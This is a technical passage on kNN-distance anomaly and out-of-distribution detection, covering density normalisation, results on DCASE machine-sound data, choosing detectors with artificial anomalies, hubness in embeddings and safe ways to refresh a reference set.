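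In their analysis, Wilkinghoff and Tan divide by a distance measured around the input, while the original method divides by one measured around the reference point. The difference matters when an input is far from all the data. Suppose an input is 2.0 from its nearest neighbour and 2.1 from the next, and both neighbours belong to a group with a typical spacing of 0.1. Dividing 2.0 by the reference point's spacing of 0.1 gives 20, but dividing it by the input's own distance of 2.1 gives 0.95, which looks ordinary.

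Wilkinghoff, Yang and colleagues tested the method on four yearly datasets from DCASE, a public challenge on machine sounds. The table averages results over five embedding systems. Each figure combines AUROCs with a partial AUROC, which covers only false-alarm rates up to 10%.

| Method | Source | Target | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.650 | 0.528 | 0.582 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.595 | 0.586 | 0.597 |
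| Standardising scores within each domain | 0.619 | 0.589 | 0.614 |
| Normalisation by division | 0.610 | 0.608 | 0.615 |
| Normalisation by subtraction | 0.624 | 0.605 | 0.620 |

Normalisation raised the target-domain score by about 8 points and lowered the source-domain score by 3 or 4. Part of that loss arises because DCASE scores each domain by comparing its normal recordings with faulty recordings from both domains. Faulty target recordings would have long distances even without a fault, and this raises the unnormalised source score. Standardising within each domain worked almost as well, but it needs domain labels and, as tested, the scores of the whole test set. The best overall result was 0.620, which is far from reliable detection.

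The number of neighbours K should be small. A target recording has only nine others from its own domain, so with K = 20 most of its neighbours come from the source domain and the sum no longer describes the local spacing. Wilkinghoff, Yang and colleagues recommend K = 1 when nothing else is known about the data. *Mind the Gap* (Wilkinghoff, Wichern and colleagues, 2026) instead varies the neighbourhood size by looking for a sudden jump in the sorted neighbour distances, which suggests that the neighbourhood has left its cluster. This made the results less sensitive to the chosen size and improved detection across several embedding models and datasets.

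Normalisation also makes the kNN distance less useful for predicting errors. The distance was originally used because models tend to make more errors where training data are sparse, and dividing by the local spacing removes that information. If the model is less accurate in the sparse domain, the correction removes a useful warning. Normalisation is safest when labelled examples show that the model is about equally accurate in both domains.

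### Choosing a detector without labelled faults

An operator who has only normal recordings can't compute an AUROC to compare detectors. Wilkinghoff and Tan tested whether the geometry of the normal data could replace the AUROC. They combined four audio encoders with 52 ways of merging the vectors from one recording, and compared the resulting 208 systems on 174 selection tasks, each for one type of machine. Normalisation improved detection in these experiments too.

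The simplest selection rule is to choose the system whose normal scores vary least. A lower bound on the AUROC shows what this rule leaves out. If normal and faulty scores are independent, with variances σ_in² and σ_out², and faulty scores are higher by Δ on average, then

AUROC ≥ Δ² / (Δ² + σ_in² + σ_out²)

With both standard deviations at 0.1, the bound is 0.82 for Δ = 0.3 but 0.33 for Δ = 0.1. Normal recordings are enough to estimate σ_in but not Δ. An encoder that gives every recording nearly the same embedding would have a very small σ_in and still be useless.

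The researchers estimated Δ using artificial anomalies, which stand in for real faults. Some were recordings of other machine types or operating conditions, and others were synthetic embeddings. For each selection rule, the table shows the rank correlation with the true AUROC and how far the selected system fell below the best one, averaged over scoring methods and tasks.

| Selection rule | Rank correlation | AUROC lost, in points |
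|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.00 | 7.9 |
| Lowest variance of normal scores | 0.16 | 5.5 |
| Best AUROC on random artificial anomalies | 0.02 | 8.0 |
| Best AUROC on varied artificial anomalies | 0.43 | 3.8 |

Score variance was a weak predictor, though better than a random choice. Its scale differed between encoders, so it was more useful for comparing systems built on the same encoder. The varied collection did best. On the evaluation tasks, it was 1.6 points better (95% interval 0.85 to 2.45) than choosing the system with the highest AUROC on labelled faults from the development machines.

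Artificial anomalies have to be difficult enough to reveal differences between systems. Nearly every kNN system separated the random ones perfectly, so they could not be used to rank the systems. The strongest collections also required information about machine types or operating conditions, which an operator may not have.

Recordings from the other domain made useful artificial anomalies for the plain kNN distance, with rank correlations of 0.28 and 0.26 on the development and evaluation tasks. After normalisation, the correlations fell to 0.01 and 0.07. This fits the derivation, since removing the difference between domains also removes what made those recordings look anomalous.

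### Reference points that are everyone's neighbour

In high-dimensional data, some reference points appear among the nearest neighbours of very many others, while some appear in no neighbour list. *scikit-hubness* (2019), which describes a software package for measuring and reducing this effect, calls the first group hubs and the second antihubs. With k = 5, a point appears in five lists on average, because each point's own list has five entries.

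Current encoders also produce hubs. *GICDM* (2026) measured them in several image encoders and found the weakest effect for DINOv2 on ImageNet. Even there, the most frequent 1% of points each appeared in over 20 nearest-neighbour lists, more than four times the average, and one point in ten appeared in none. Without hubs, the top 1% would appear only slightly more than twice as often as average, and fewer than one point in a hundred would appear in no list.

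A hub matters most if it should not be in the reference set. A corrupted image that is a hub can shorten the distances of many inputs that have little in common with it. The effect is greatest for k = 1. With k = 50, removing one point can only replace the 50th distance with the 51st. An operator can count how often each reference point appears as a neighbour and inspect the most frequent ones by hand.

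Some older detectors use these counts as a score and flag points that appear in few neighbour lists. *CFOF* (2019) explains that this fails in high dimensions because most points become antihubs, so the detector gives the vast majority of the data the same score.

Scaling vectors to unit length helps here too. *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* (2023) simulated normally distributed data with increasing numbers of dimensions and measured the skewness of the neighbour counts. It rose from −0.10 to 2.32 and then 11.62 for unscaled vectors, but only from 0.05 to 0.27 and 0.37 for scaled ones. Unscaled points near the centre are close to all the others, and scaling leaves no points there. Local density normalisation may reduce the skewness further, because it increases the normalised distance to points with very close neighbours.

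### Refreshing the reference set

If the new X-ray machine is permanent, the operator can recalibrate the threshold or add the machine's images to the reference set. If the average distance has risen by 0.10, raising the threshold from 0.56 to 0.66 would restore a 5% false-alarm rate. But if the old machine is still in use, the higher threshold would flag only 0.4% of its normal images and miss more of its unusual ones. Separate thresholds avoid this when the system records which machine produced each image.

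Adding images to the reference set shortens the distances themselves, but it can also make the monitor accept bad inputs. Suppose a program adds 10,000 recent images, and 100 of them show an implant that the classifier always misreads. With k = 50, the next image of the implant may pass because all its nearest neighbours are among those 100. With k = 200, some neighbours must come from outside that group, so the distance stays longer, but a large k also makes legitimate rare groups look unfamiliar.

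Adding only the images that the monitor accepts doesn't solve the problem. With k = 1 and a threshold of 0.56, an image at a distance of 0.5 from the original data enters the set, and the next can be another 0.5 beyond it. After three refreshes, the set can contain an image more than 1 unit away from all the original data.

A safer procedure relies on labels:

1. Draw a random sample of images from the new machine, including flagged ones, and have experts label them.
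2. Compare the model's accuracy on this sample with its accuracy on the old machine.
3. If accuracy has held up, add some of the correctly classified images to the reference set and keep a separate random part of the sample for calibration.
4. Recompute the scores and thresholds, then score a fixed collection of inputs that the monitor should flag. Undo the refresh if it now misses more of them.

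The fixed collection can include past failures and artificial anomalies, and its contents should never be added to the reference set. If the operator also keeps the original reference set, they can measure how far the accepted images have drifted from it.

At first, the new machine will still have far fewer reference images than the old one. In tests by Wilkinghoff, Yang and colleagues, creating extra target recordings by interpolating between existing ones raised the combined result from 0.582 to 0.600, a smaller gain than normalisation gave. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) proposes adapting during use, with two prototypes that track the direction separating familiar from unfamiliar inputs as the data shift. Any method that updates itself from unlabelled inputs needs the same check against a fixed collection, because harmless and harmful shifts can move the embeddings by the same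 amount.
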